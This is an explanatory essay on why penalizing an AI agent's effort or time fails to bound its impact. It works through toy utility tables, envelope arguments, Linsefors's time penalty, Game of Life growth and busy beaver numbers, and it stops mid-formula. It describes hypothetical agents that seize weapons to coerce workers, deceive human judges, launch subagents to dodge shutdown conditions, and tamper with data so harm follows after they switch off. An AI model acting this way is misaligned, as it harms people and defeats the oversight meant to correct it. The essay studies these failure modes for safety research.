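# Why charging an AI agent for effort does not limit its impact

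## What an effort penalty is and what it was meant to do

An effort penalty is a deduction that a designer builds into an AI agent's score for the computation, energy, time or money the agent uses to reach its goal, or for the number of actions it takes. Writers on AI safety have proposed such penalties to keep capable agents moderate. They reasoned that if every further bit of work lowers the score, the agent will do a decent job and then stop, much as most people do.

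Most of the terms defined here come from decision theory. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses *agent* to mean a system that pursues goals by carrying out a series of actions. A *plan* is any course of action open to the agent, and the *null action* is doing nothing. *Utility* is a number that ranks outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal. Since an agent rarely knows how a plan will turn out, it compares plans by *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A *maximizer* always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. *Effort* is whatever the designer penalizes the agent for using. *Impact* is how different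 the world ends up from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an AI alignment article on the reference site Arbital. A user asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink, hoping it will do that and stop. The worry is that it will fill the galaxies with pink cars.

### Why a limited goal does not make a limited agent

Suppose the designer sets the utility at 1 if at least one car is pink and at 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest. A second pink car adds no utility, so one might expect the agent to stop after painting the first.

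A maximizer would keep working after painting one car pink. Its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p, the probability that at least one car is pink. The agent ranks plans by that probability alone, so, in Arbital's figures, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. One coat of paint may bring the chance to 0.999, but the camera could still be faulty, or the owner could repaint the car next week, and the agent can reduce each of these doubts with more effort. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an article in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example in which the AI uses extra energy to make sure that a car is red, then builds defences around it so that nobody can ever paint it blue. In the extreme case, if converting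 all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility.

More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect it could secure, there is a better one that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule).

The argument assumes that the agent never becomes completely certain of success and that it loses nothing by using more resources. The first assumption is hard to deny for anything that learns about the world through sensors. The second is a design choice, and an effort penalty changes it.

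In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that designers build satisficers, which accept any plan that meets a threshold, instead of maximizers. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of success, painting the car once is acceptable, but so is a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, and the rule doesn't determine which of the two the agent should take. Whether a satisficer behaves moderately therefore depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a clever system with the task of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips and a threshold of 99.9%. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible, and that plan may well meet the threshold. Bostrom himself acknowledged this flaw.

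### Mild optimization and low impact

A designer would like the agent to show *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In Arbital's description, a mild optimizer told to paint cars has no drive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The article lists thirteen other names for the idea, including "soft optimization", and people arguably recognize it more easily than they define it. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) locates the difficulty in the word "just", as in "just paint all cars pink". An agent that followed the "just" would not paint everything in the world pink in case some of it counts as a car, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the future with pink cars.

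Mild optimization is easy to confuse with low impact. Alignment Forum's *Low impact* describes a low-impact agent as one that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. In the formal version, the designer chooses one policy to count as "the AI does nothing" and penalizes every other policy in proportion to the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. Such an agent should not, for instance, paint cars with self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the cars are painted.

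An agent can have either property without the other. It can have a low-impact goal and pursue it with full force, driving its side effects as close to zero as it can. Yudkowsky mentions that such an agent might freeze everything within reach so that it changes less, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the pink cars. A search that hard would also tend to find any subtle flaw in the definition of impact. Arbital also concedes that an agent that only optimizes mildly might hit on a "weak" solution, one that took little effort, that still turned the galaxies into pink cars. The article therefore asks for both properties, together with a small and clearly achievable goal.

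The main reason to penalize effort rather than impact is that impact has proved very hard to define. If a designer counts every causal influence as impact, each act of the agent, down to the switching of a transistor, has some minute influence on everything in its future. Every plan then incurs the same maximal penalty, and according to the Alignment Forum, the agent behaves as if there were no penalty at all. Measures of distance have a different problem. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to build a house for its operator. Living in the house will change the operator's life for years, and all of that counts as impact, so the system may get a better score by building the house and then keeping the operator out of it. Effort looks far easier to measure, because an electricity meter or a log of processor time gives a number, and the designer needs no theory of which changes to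 the world matter.

### Putting a price on effort

In its simplest form the proposal replaces the agent's utility U with

U − λC

where C is the effort that the agent spends and λ (lambda) is the price of effort, in units of utility per unit of effort. The agent then maximizes the expected value of the whole expression. Some invented numbers for the pink car show how this should work. Let effort come in arbitrary units, with one unit for a single coat of paint, and let λ be 0.001.

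| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Effort | Score without the charge | Score with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint the car once | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Paint, inspect, repaint, post a guard | 0.9999 | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9899 |
| Turn all reachable matter into pink cars | 0.999999 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.999999 | about −1,000,000,000 |

Without the effort penalty, the agent narrowly prefers the last plan, but with it, it paints the car once. The guard raises the chance of success by 0.0009 and takes nine more units of effort, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.0001. Painting the car at all is worthwhile as long as λ is below 0.999. Between those two values, the agent does what its user had in mind. They are nearly four orders of magnitude apart, so in this toy case the designer could set λ quite imprecisely and still get the right behaviour.

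With an effort penalty, the condition about ergs also fails. One more erg of precaution may always raise the probability of success, but the agent's score falls if that precaution adds less to expected utility than the penalty subtracts. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to choose between two plans that both pass a satisficer's threshold, which a satisficer doesn't have.

### The case for laziness

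The intuition behind an effort penalty comes from everyday observation of people. Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from a familiar claim in AI safety that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire power, because power makes it more likely to succeed and harder to interfere with. Henage observes that ordinary people mostly don't act this way, and that lack of intelligence can't explain this, because the claim is supposed to hold for an AI of human intelligence too. He attributes the difference to motivation. People like comfort and dislike hard work, and very few spend sixty years working at full capacity to bend humanity to their will. He writes that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world, yet lazy people are often nice and quite willing to answer questions.

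His concrete scheme differs a little from U − λC. At any given time, half of the AI's utility depends on not working above a certain threshold during the next hour. An AI that behaves well has secured 50% of its utility after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Seen from the start, the twenty-fourth hour carries less than a ten-millionth of the total. Henage intended to penalize hard work "right now" most, but an AI that looks ahead from the first hour loses almost nothing by planning to work hard tomorrow. A constant penalty per unit of effort avoids that problem.

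Thomas Kwa, the first commenter on Henage's post, classed the idea as an impact measure. Another commenter, Jon Garcia, replied that the post was about how much effort an AI puts into satisfying its preferences, not how much effect it has, "although the two are very tightly linked". He proposed measuring effort in joules. The AI would predict how much energy it would take to reach each goal it considers, and would pass over more satisfying goals that require too much more energy. His example is an AI that values smiles on human faces. It could speak friendly words to everybody or wire everybody's facial muscles into a permanent smile, and the wiring takes much more energy. Garcia suggested also penalising the computation used in planning, again in joules, so that the AI would favour simple plans that people can understand and react to. He said the idea came with no guarantees and was not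 close to a solution to alignment, but might be a useful tool.

A related complaint about present-day language models concerns untidy software rather than catastrophe. Bryan Cantrill, an engineer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a model gives up nothing by doing more work, so it will keep adding code to a system, whereas limited time forces human programmers to economize somewhat. This is some reason to think that penalizing effort can improve how an agent works, as well as reduce how much it does.

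*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, grants that nobody has to fear a tyrant in someone who only wants to relax in the sun. But it asks people who profess no vast ambitions whether they might consider wiping out malaria if they had a friendly and reliable genie. Laziness of that kind is a reluctance to work, and a person can have it and still want very large changes. The paper adds that a smarter agent with more resources gets more done for the same effort. The good record of lazy people is therefore weaker evidence that a lazy AI would be safe than it looks, because taking over the world is an enormous amount of work for a human being, and we haven't seen what lazy people would do if it took only an afternoon.

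### What MIRI asked for

Six years before Henage's post, Taylor and colleagues had described the problem in similar everyday terms in MIRI's agenda. They wanted a way to have an AI system "not try so hard". Such a system would put in enough effort to do the job decently and with a good chance of success, and its plans would be clever, but not as clever as possible. They noted that many AI systems of the time were already mild optimizers, only because they lacked the resources and capabilities to optimize harder, and that designers could rely on this less as systems improved.

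U − λC resembles what Taylor and colleagues had in mind. It has the form of *regularization*, the machine-learning practice of adding a term to the score that discourages extreme solutions. But they hoped to regularize optimization itself, and they wrote that it was not yet clear how to do this because it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. To their knowledge, nobody had tried. An effort penalty avoids this problem by penalizing something a designer can measure, on the assumption that hard optimization and high effort go together.

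Limiting a program's effort does limit what it can achieve in some settings. Taylor and colleagues give the example of computer games, where developers limit how many moves ahead the program searches so that a human player has a chance. This works in chess because the program can only choose moves, and every choice goes through the capped search. An agent that acts in the wider world has other options. Taylor and colleagues recognized this, writing that it would be much simpler to tune a system's capabilities to a good-enough level if one could be sure that the system would not modify itself or outsource computation to the physical world.

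The standard objection to the effort penalty is that a plan can take an agent very little effort and still have an extreme effect, because the agent can start a process that keeps going by itself or build another system that optimizes without limit. The penalty counts only the agent's own effort, and nothing in U − λC ties that effort to how much the world changes.

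## What the penalty bounds and what it leaves open

An effort penalty does come with a guarantee. Write the score of plan a as U(a) − λC(a), where U(a) and C(a) are the utility and the effort that the agent expects and λ is above zero. The null action is always among the options, and its score is just its utility, U(null). The agent takes the plan with the highest score, a*, which must therefore score at least as well as the null action:

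U(a*) − λC(a*) ≥ U(null)

Moving the terms around gives

C(a*) ≤ (U(a*) − U(null)) / λ

No plan has a utility above the maximum, Umax, and doing nothing can't have a utility below the minimum, Umin, so

C(a*) ≤ (Umax − Umin) / λ

In the pink car example, utility runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.001, so the agent never chooses a plan that it expects to take more than 1,000 units of effort. Doubling λ halves this limit. The limit rules out turning all reachable matter into pink cars, even if the designer never thought of that plan.

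The guarantee holds only if utility has an upper limit. If the agent gained a point for every pink car in existence, a large enough fleet could justify any amount of effort. The limit on effort also applies only to the effort the agent expects, and a plan can turn out to take more. Since effort is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of it exceeding ten times the limit is at most one in ten by the agent's own estimates. This is a fairly weak assurance, and it is no assurance at all if the estimates are bad.

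The derivation limits whatever quantity C the designer subtracts, whether or not it is effort. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a similar formula, U = u − μR, where u is the AI's task, R is a penalty for its impact and μ sets how much that penalty matters. They too required u to have an upper limit, so that the AI wouldn't accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. If doing nothing has no impact, then by the argument above R can't exceed the range of u divided by μ. Their formula therefore limits impact directly, provided that somebody can define R, whereas a penalty on effort limits only effort.

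### The missing premise

To get from a limit on effort to a limit on impact, the designer needs a further premise. Let I(a) be the impact of plan a. The premise is that there is some fixed function f, which never decreases as effort rises, such that

I(a) ≤ f(C(a)) for every plan a open to the agent

If that is true, the impact of the chosen plan is at most f((Umax − Umin)/λ). For example, a robot might only be able to paint cars by hand, using one unit of effort per car. If impact is the number of cars that change colour, then f(C) = C, and with λ at 0.001 the robot repaints at most 1,000 cars.

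The function f also has to give tolerable values for every amount of effort the agent might spend. In a finite world, a designer could always set f equal to the largest possible impact at every level of effort. The premise would then be true but useless, because it would imply only that the agent's impact is no greater than that maximum.

M(B) is the largest impact of any plan that takes at most B units of effort. The penalty sets B, but the world and the agent's abilities determine M(B), and the designer doesn't control either of them through λ. If the task takes ten units, B must be at least ten. If an extreme plan takes four, any budget large enough for the task also allows the extreme plan.

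Jon Garcia's reply to Henage that effort and effect are "very tightly linked" amounts to an informal version of this premise. The premise is true of much everyday work. For example, digging a garden twice as large takes about twice as much effort. The standard objection is that the premise does not always hold, because of self-sustaining processes and *subagents* (separate systems that an agent creates or starts and that then act towards a goal).

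The premise can also be true of one agent and false of a more capable successor. When an agent learns to do something new, it gains options and loses none, so M(B) can go up but not down, while the limit on effort stays the same. A designer who tests a value of λ on a weak system and finds its behaviour moderate has learned how much that system can do within that limit, but the next system may be able to do far more with the same effort.

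### Three plans

Denying the premise shows only that the penalty permits extreme plans. Whether the agent chooses one depends on how its score compares with the scores of the alternatives. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the agent has three options.

| Plan | Expected utility | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.95 | 10 |
| Extreme plan | 0.999 | 4 |

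The extreme plan scores 0.999 − 4λ, which is above zero when λ is below about 0.25. The careful plan scores 0.95 − 10λ, which starts lower and falls faster as λ increases, so it scores lower than the extreme plan for every λ ≥ 0.

| Price of effort, λ | Score of careful plan | Score of extreme plan | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.999 | Extreme plan |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.799 | Extreme plan |
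| 0.2 | −1.05 | 0.199 | Extreme plan |
| 0.3 | −2.05 | −0.201 | Nothing |

No value of λ makes the agent choose the careful plan. It chooses the extreme plan when λ is below about 0.25 and does nothing when λ is above that. Raising λ toward that threshold strengthens the agent's preference for the extreme plan, because the careful plan takes six more units of effort. The extreme plan leads the careful plan by 0.049 with no effort penalty and by 1.249 when λ is 0.2.

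Changing the form of the penalty doesn't help in this case, because the extreme plan has both higher utility and lower effort than the careful plan. Any score that rises with utility and falls with effort will rank the extreme plan first, even if each additional unit of effort is penalized more heavily than the one before. A hard cap with no penalty below it doesn't help either, since any cap that allows the careful plan's ten units of effort also allows the extreme plan's four.

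Now suppose that the extreme plan takes 40 units of effort and everything else stays the same. The agent prefers the careful plan to doing nothing if λ is below 0.095. It prefers the careful plan to the extreme one if the penalty on the extreme plan's 30 additional units of effort exceeds its 0.049 of additional utility, which is true if λ is above 0.049/30, or about 0.0016. Between those two values of λ, the agent chooses the careful plan. The upper value is nearly sixty times the lower, so the designer doesn't have to set λ very precisely. Proponents of effort penalties have this situation in mind, and the penalty would work as they hope if extreme plans always took much more effort than careful ones.

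The careful plan can win only if the extreme plan takes more than about 10.5 units of effort. At 10.3 units, the extreme plan takes slightly more effort than the careful plan, but the careful plan beats it only when λ is above 0.049/0.3, or about 0.163, and doing nothing is then better than either. At 11 units, the careful plan wins when λ is between 0.049 and 0.095, a much narrower range than at 40 units.

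### Which plans a price can select

A graph makes the general rule behind these cases easier to see. Each plan is a point, with its effort on the horizontal axis and its expected utility on the vertical axis. Plans with equal scores lie on a line with slope λ, because each extra unit of effort must add λ units of expected utility to keep the score unchanged. If we lower a line of slope λ from above all the points, the first point it touches is the plan with the highest score, which is the one the agent chooses.

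A straight line lowered from above can only touch points on the outer edge of the set. This edge, called the *upper concave envelope*, is shaped like a string pulled tight over the tops of the points. The agent can't choose a plan below the string at any λ.

To prove this, suppose plan b lies directly below the straight segment that joins plans a and c. Then, for some t between 0 and 1, b's effort equals tC(a) + (1 − t)C(c), while its utility is less than tU(a) + (1 − t)U(c). Subtracting λ times the effort shows that b's score is less than the same weighted average of the scores of a and c. An average can't exceed the larger of the two scores, so for every λ, a or c scores higher than b.

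The agent will choose a plan at a positive price only if the plan lies on the part of the envelope that rises from left to right. In the first version of the example, the string rises from the null action to the extreme plan and then slopes gently down to the careful plan. The careful plan is on the envelope, but a line that touches the envelope there has a negative slope. The designer would have to give the agent a bonus of about 0.008 per unit of effort, rather than a penalty, before it chose the careful plan. When the extreme plan takes 40 units of effort, the string rises steeply from the null action to the careful plan, with a slope of 0.095, and then much more gently to the extreme plan, with a slope of about 0.0016. The agent chooses the careful plan at prices between these two slopes.

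At 10.3 units, the careful plan lies just below the straight line between doing nothing and the extreme plan. A hard cap of exactly ten units would lead the agent to choose the careful plan, but no penalty per unit of effort would. A cap could therefore work a little better than a penalty in some cases, but only where the extreme plan takes more effort than the careful one, and the designer would have to know roughly where to set the cap.

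### Tuning the price

A designer who doesn't know the effort and utility of every plan can't draw this graph. The natural alternative is to start with a penalty on effort so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it slowly until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this procedure for μ, the weight on their impact penalty, and didn't think it especially safe. They wrote that a designer might lower μ in a million small steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

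Naiff and Goel (2023) raise the same concern in *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on this kind of AI. Lowering μ step by step assumes a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a range in between that is both safe and effective. If the transition isn't smooth, that range will be hard to find and may be unstable. They add that a designer may not notice having left it, because the agent may know of long-term effects that people don't foresee.

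Both works are about penalties on impact, but their warning also applies to penalties on effort, and the envelope shows why the transition can be abrupt. As λ falls, the agent's choice stays at one corner of the envelope until λ passes a threshold, then jumps to the next corner. In the first example, the only jump is from doing nothing to the extreme plan, at a λ of about 0.25, and lowering λ in smaller steps doesn't make that jump smaller.

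The jumps can also come in the reverse of the order a cautious designer expects. If the extreme plan instead costs 4 units and has a utility of 0.90, a little below the careful plan's 0.95, all three options are on the rising part of the envelope. The agent does nothing when λ is above 0.225, takes the extreme plan when λ is between about 0.0083 and 0.225, and takes the careful plan when λ is below 0.0083. A designer who starts with a high price and lowers it therefore reaches the extreme plan before the careful one. The careful plan requires a very low price, and in this toy case a price of zero would work just as well, so the agent gives up the careful plan only because of the penalty.

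Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry was that μ might have no safe range. If people can tell that an AI has done anything, they may report and comment on it, and it could affect economic policy or future AI development. Perhaps any useful action has a large impact in that sense, and the AI must either do nothing or change a great deal. An effort penalty can lack a safe range even when a useful, low-impact plan is available, because that plan may take more effort than an extreme one, as the careful plan does in the three-plan example.

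Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent perhaps shouldn't take actions that are off the *efficient frontier* of utility and impact. They borrow the idea from economics, where investors weigh return against risk. A plan is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good in both respects and better in one. The careful plan is on the frontier because the extreme plan has slightly higher utility but an enormously larger impact. If effort replaces impact, the careful plan falls off the frontier because the extreme plan has higher utility and takes less effort.

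### Charging for time

In 2019 Linda Linsefors worked out a proposal in which the effort is time. The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

where T is the length of time since the agent started optimizing and U(T) is a utility with an upper and a lower limit, which depends only on the state of the world at T. The agent chooses T itself, as part of choosing its plan. As it works, it gains less and less from each additional hour, and eventually the gain is smaller than the charge, so it finishes.

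Suppose an agent has a task that it will have completed after T days with probability 1 − e^(−T/2), and that λ is 0.01 per day. The chance of success rises quickly at first and then levels off. One more day stops being worthwhile after about 7.8 days, when the chance of success is 98%. The derivation at the start of the section gives a limit for all tasks of this kind:

Tmax = (Umax − Umin) / λ

With utility between 0 and 1, that is 100 days. Linsefors let the agent choose T because the designer doesn't know in advance when further work will bring diminishing returns. A fixed deadline might come too early or leave the agent with time to spare. Here, the designer sets the maximum through U and λ, and the agent chooses when to stop within that limit.

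She penalized time instead of impact because she thought an impact measure would add no safety if it relied on the AI's understanding of human values. But she thought a value-neutral measure was almost impossible to define, because the world can change in too many ways. Time is neutral and varies in only one way. One commenter questioned her claim about impact measures, asking why attainable utility preservation would need information about human values. Naiff and Goel describe that method as penalizing an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. The question is fair, but the argument that time is easy to measure doesn't depend on the answer.

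Linsefors preferred physical time to clock ticks or a count of computing operations, and called this an intuition. Physical time covers both thinking and acting, which probably leaves fewer loopholes. It also covers delegation, which is an advantage over most other measures of effort. An agent penalized only for its own computation can reduce the penalty by getting another machine to do the work, but physical time passes whoever does the work. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar weakness in impact measures that concern what the agent itself is able to do. Such measures apply to the agent's own states and actions, so an agent that must not increase its own abilities can create a subagent with those abilities instead.

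The time penalty does not depend on how much happens at once. An agent that uses a million computers for an hour incurs the same penalty as an agent that uses one computer for an hour. The penalty therefore favours work that can be done in parallel, and it puts no limit on how large an operation can become before T.

Relativity also complicates the use of physical time, because observers in motion relative to each other disagree about which events happen at time T. Linsefors considered this a big problem, but commenters thought it could be dealt with. One suggested measuring T in a single frame of reference, centred on the AI at the start. However the AI travelled, its own clock would show no more than T at the deadline. Another suggested charging for the size of the region of spacetime the agent optimizes over, or for the size of the region's boundary, to discourage odd shapes.

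### What happens when the time is up

U(T) − λT doesn't determine what the agent does after T. Linsefors thought it unwise to leave a powerful optimizer running without a goal, since a tiny accidental incentive might be enough to make it start optimizing again. Also, if the agent isn't sure whether T has passed, it will keep maximizing as if it hadn't, because its actions affect its utility only if T is still to come. Its behaviour gets stranger as that becomes less likely.

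She therefore added a third term, the probability that the AI is off at time T:

U(T) − λT + P(AI is off at T)

She had no objective definition of "off", so she relied on human judgement. The AI is off if a person at the start, shown the state of the world at T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off. Since this definition needs a human judge anyway, she suggested also asking that the world at T is not significantly worse, or in greater danger, than it was at the start. The extra term is worth up to one point of utility, so it raises the limit on T to (Umax − Umin + 1)/λ, which is 200 days in the example above.

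Linsefors expected the time penalty mainly to stop the AI from exploiting flaws in its goal too hard, and wrote that it does little about side effects the designer hasn't tried to specify. One commenter thought it could work well as an extra precaution, combined with another way of reducing impact. The others were more doubtful. One observed that a large enough λ makes the AI safe but useless. Another asked how anybody would set λ safely, and whether the agent wasn't still searching all plans and all values of T for the highest score, which would not be mild optimization.

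One of the replies is that penalizing time can favor extreme plans because they are faster. Suppose the utility is 1 if an easily built widget exists and 0 if it doesn't. Ordering the parts normally takes a few weeks. It may be quicker to seize control of nuclear weapons and threaten the world, so that everyone at the widget factory works nonstop until they die of exhaustion. The AI could also build the widget with self-replicating nanotechnology, with no reason to care whether the nanotechnology is toxic or whether anyone can stop it afterwards. As in the three-plan example, the careful plan incurs the larger penalty. If the normal order takes 21 days, the threat takes two, and λ is 0.01 per day, the agent prefers the order only if it is over 19 percentage points more likely to succeed.

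The requirement that the world be in good condition at T would rule out the outcome with the dead factory workers. But the same critic pointed out that this leaves the whole difficulty to human judgement. If a person could reliably tell from a description of the world whether everything was all right, that judgement would provide most of the safety and the time penalty would add little. The commenter who liked the idea as an extra precaution suggested that the penalty might still help the judge. An AI whose score depends on human approval normally has a reason to fool people, but if it is also penalised for time, honesty might be quicker than an elaborate deception. That is plausible where deception is slow, but a capable system might need very little time to deceive.

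The same commenter criticized schemes of this type in general because the agent can create a subagent and turn itself off. If the subagent is powerful enough, the best policy might be to create it and stop almost immediately, with T close to zero. How much this affects Linsefors's version depends on what U rewards. If U at time T rewards only a widget that already exists, an agent that stops before its subagent has built anything gains nothing. If U also rewards how likely the widget is to exist later, or how secure it will be, the agent may get nearly the full reward as soon as its subagent starts work. The commenter proposed replacing the utility function with a reward for past achievements, which would remove the incentive to control what happens after T.

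In principle, the definition of "off" rules out subagents that are still running, but applying it requires the judge to recognize them. Another commenter noted that if one ignores subagents and assumes a sharp boundary between the AI and the rest of the world, "off" is easy to define as the state in which all the AI's future outputs are zero. According to *The subagent problem is really hard*, an AI that is properly motivated to do some action and then turn itself off has no reason to want the same of its subagents. The essay adds that without a definition of "agent" or "subagent", designers can't easily close other loopholes. Its example is an alien agent on an asteroid that will optimize the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. An AI that left no subagents behind would then trigger the optimization that the rule was meant to prevent.

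An AI can also cause harm after T without building a subagent. The critic who described the widget factory imagined an AI that alters some physics data, so that human researchers later run an experiment they believe to be safe and destroy the universe by collapsing the quantum vacuum (the lowest-energy state of empty space). At time T the AI is off, nothing it built is running, and the world looks much as it did before. A perfect judge would see that the world was in greater danger, but an ordinary judge would have to notice a few wrong numbers in a data set. The critic regarded building a subagent as just one form of unwanted influence.

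## Starting a process that keeps going by itself

A person who drops a lit match in a dry forest has done almost no work, but the fire may burn for weeks. The fire is a *self-sustaining process*, which continues or grows without further effort from the person who started it. An agent penalized only for its own effort gets the same small penalty for starting such a process, however far it spreads.

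Nearly all of the fire's energy comes from the wood rather than the match. Each burning tree can set light to its neighbours, so the fire grows, and it doesn't stop when it has burned as much as the person wanted. A process that lacks one of these features usually does much less. A clockwork toy moves by itself, but only on the energy somebody put in by winding it. A thermostat, Arbital's example of a device that controls one part of its surroundings, can draw outside power for years, but it doesn't make more thermostats, and it turns the heating off at a set temperature.

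A self-sustaining process needs no goal of its own. One commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* wrote that a satisficer might build a self-copying machine that makes paper clips, which would be nowhere near a maximizer but "still insanely dangerous". Another commenter worried that a satisficer might build helpers to gather resources, and that the helpers would carry on unsupervised after it reached its goal.

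Growth also has a threshold. Suppose that each unit of a process, such as a burning tree or a copy of a machine, produces r new units on average before it stops working. One original unit leads to r units in the next generation, r² in the one after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, the sum has no limit. The hundredth generation alone has nearly 14,000 units on average, and the process keeps growing until it runs short of material. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 may take hardly any extra effort, since a fire might need only a slightly drier forest. The largest impact that an agent can have with B units of effort, M(B), can therefore jump at the point where B first allows a process with r above 1.

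### Ten cells that grow for ever

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is an exact example. It is played on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The player chooses which cells are live at the start and does nothing after that.

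Most small patterns die out or settle down, but a few keep growing. According to LifeWiki's *Infinite growth/Snippet*, a pattern has infinite growth if, for any number N, there is a step at which more than N cells are live. In 1971 Charles Corderman found patterns of 11 live cells that do this, and in November 1997 Paul Callahan found two with only 10. One of Callahan's ten-cell patterns from that year, which fits into a box of eight cells by six, appears in LifeWiki's *RLE:10cellinfinitegrowth*. Here O marks a live cell:

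```
......O.
....O.OO
....O.O.
....O...
..O.....
O.O.....
```

This pattern turns into a *switch engine*, a cluster that travels across the grid and leaves debris. *A single switch engine which survives*, an online guide to the pattern, describes an engine that repeats a cycle of 288 steps and leaves a zigzag trail of blocks. A block is a square of four live cells. Each cell survives because it has three live neighbours, and no dead cell next to the block has more than two, so no new cells come alive. The blocks therefore stay in place while the engine keeps adding more, and the number of live cells rises without limit.

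The smallest pattern that grows forever has ten cells. A researcher who worked with Callahan recalls in *Making switch-engines* that Callahan surveyed all patterns of up to nine cells and found none with infinite growth. Eight cells can start a switch engine, but the debris it leaves behind catches up with it and destroys it. If we count each cell the player fills in as a unit of effort and each live cell later on as a unit of impact, ten units is the least effort that can have unlimited impact.

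A few more cells can also make the growth much faster. According to *Conway's Game of Life*, in October 2014 Michael Simkin found a 24-cell pattern that grows quadratically, meaning that the number of live cells rises with the square of the number of steps. The cell count somewhat understates the effort needed to create this pattern, because the 24 cells are scattered over a box 39,786 cells wide and 143 high, and most of the work was finding where to put them.

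Growth of this kind can also start by chance. Enthusiasts have run trillions of random starting patterns in the Game of Life, and some have grown without limit. As of June 2018, every such case without built-in symmetry involved one of two types of switch engine. An agent that disturbs a complicated system could in principle set off a growing process by accident, although this is rare in the Game of Life.

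Growth is easier in the Game of Life than in the physical world because the grid never ends and updating the cells uses up nothing. The game proves that a fixed amount of effort can have unlimited effects under very simple rules, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens where space and energy are scarce.

### Short programs that run for a very long time

Even if a designer allows an agent to start only processes that eventually stop, those processes could run for a very long time. The length of a program doesn't reliably predict how long it will run.

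The standard result concerns *Turing machines*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies either what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or that the machine halts. A machine with n states has 2n entries in its table, so n measures the length of the program. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the *busy beaver function* S(n). It considers only the n-state machines that eventually halt when started on a tape of zeros, and gives the largest number of steps any of them takes.

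Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved the value for five states and listed the known values and bounds:

| States | Entries in the table | Most steps before halting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 107 |
| 5 | 10 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 12 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 2↑↑4 is a tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. A tower of 65,536 twos gives a number far too long to write out, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower with that many twos. This was the best lower bound for six states that Blanchard and colleagues gave in September 2025. A table with twelve entries can thus describe a machine that halts, but only after more steps than any physical computer could carry out.

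No computable function is an upper bound on S(n). Suppose a computer could calculate a function f that was at least as large as S(n) for every n. To find out whether an n-state machine ever halts, one would calculate f(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. This procedure would solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it, so f can't exist.

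Suppose effort is the length of the program an agent writes, and impact is the number of steps the program runs. Then the function f that the earlier argument needed exists, but nobody can compute it or any function above it. So a designer who limits the length of programs has no general method for working out the resulting limit on their running time.

Watching a program run for a while doesn't settle whether it will ever stop, either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine called Skelet #1 that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an infinite loop. Someone who watched it for a trillion steps would see no sign of the loop.

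However, an agent that ran one of these machines on its own hardware would be penalized for every step, because each step takes computing time. If the agent writes the program and somebody else's computer runs it, an effort penalty does not cover those steps unless the designer also penalizes the agent for the resources the process later uses.

### The cost of design and the cost of launch

Finding a self-sustaining process can take vastly more effort than starting one. Twenty-six years passed between Corderman's 11-cell patterns and Callahan's 10-cell ones, but anyone can now copy the ten cells onto a grid in a few seconds. The busy beaver has a similar history. In 1983 the University of Dortmund held a two-day competition to find long-running five-state machines, and Uwe Schult won with one that ran for 134,467 steps. Six years later, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine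 that runs for 47,176,870 steps, although its table has only ten entries.

We can write the effort of an extreme plan as

C = D + L

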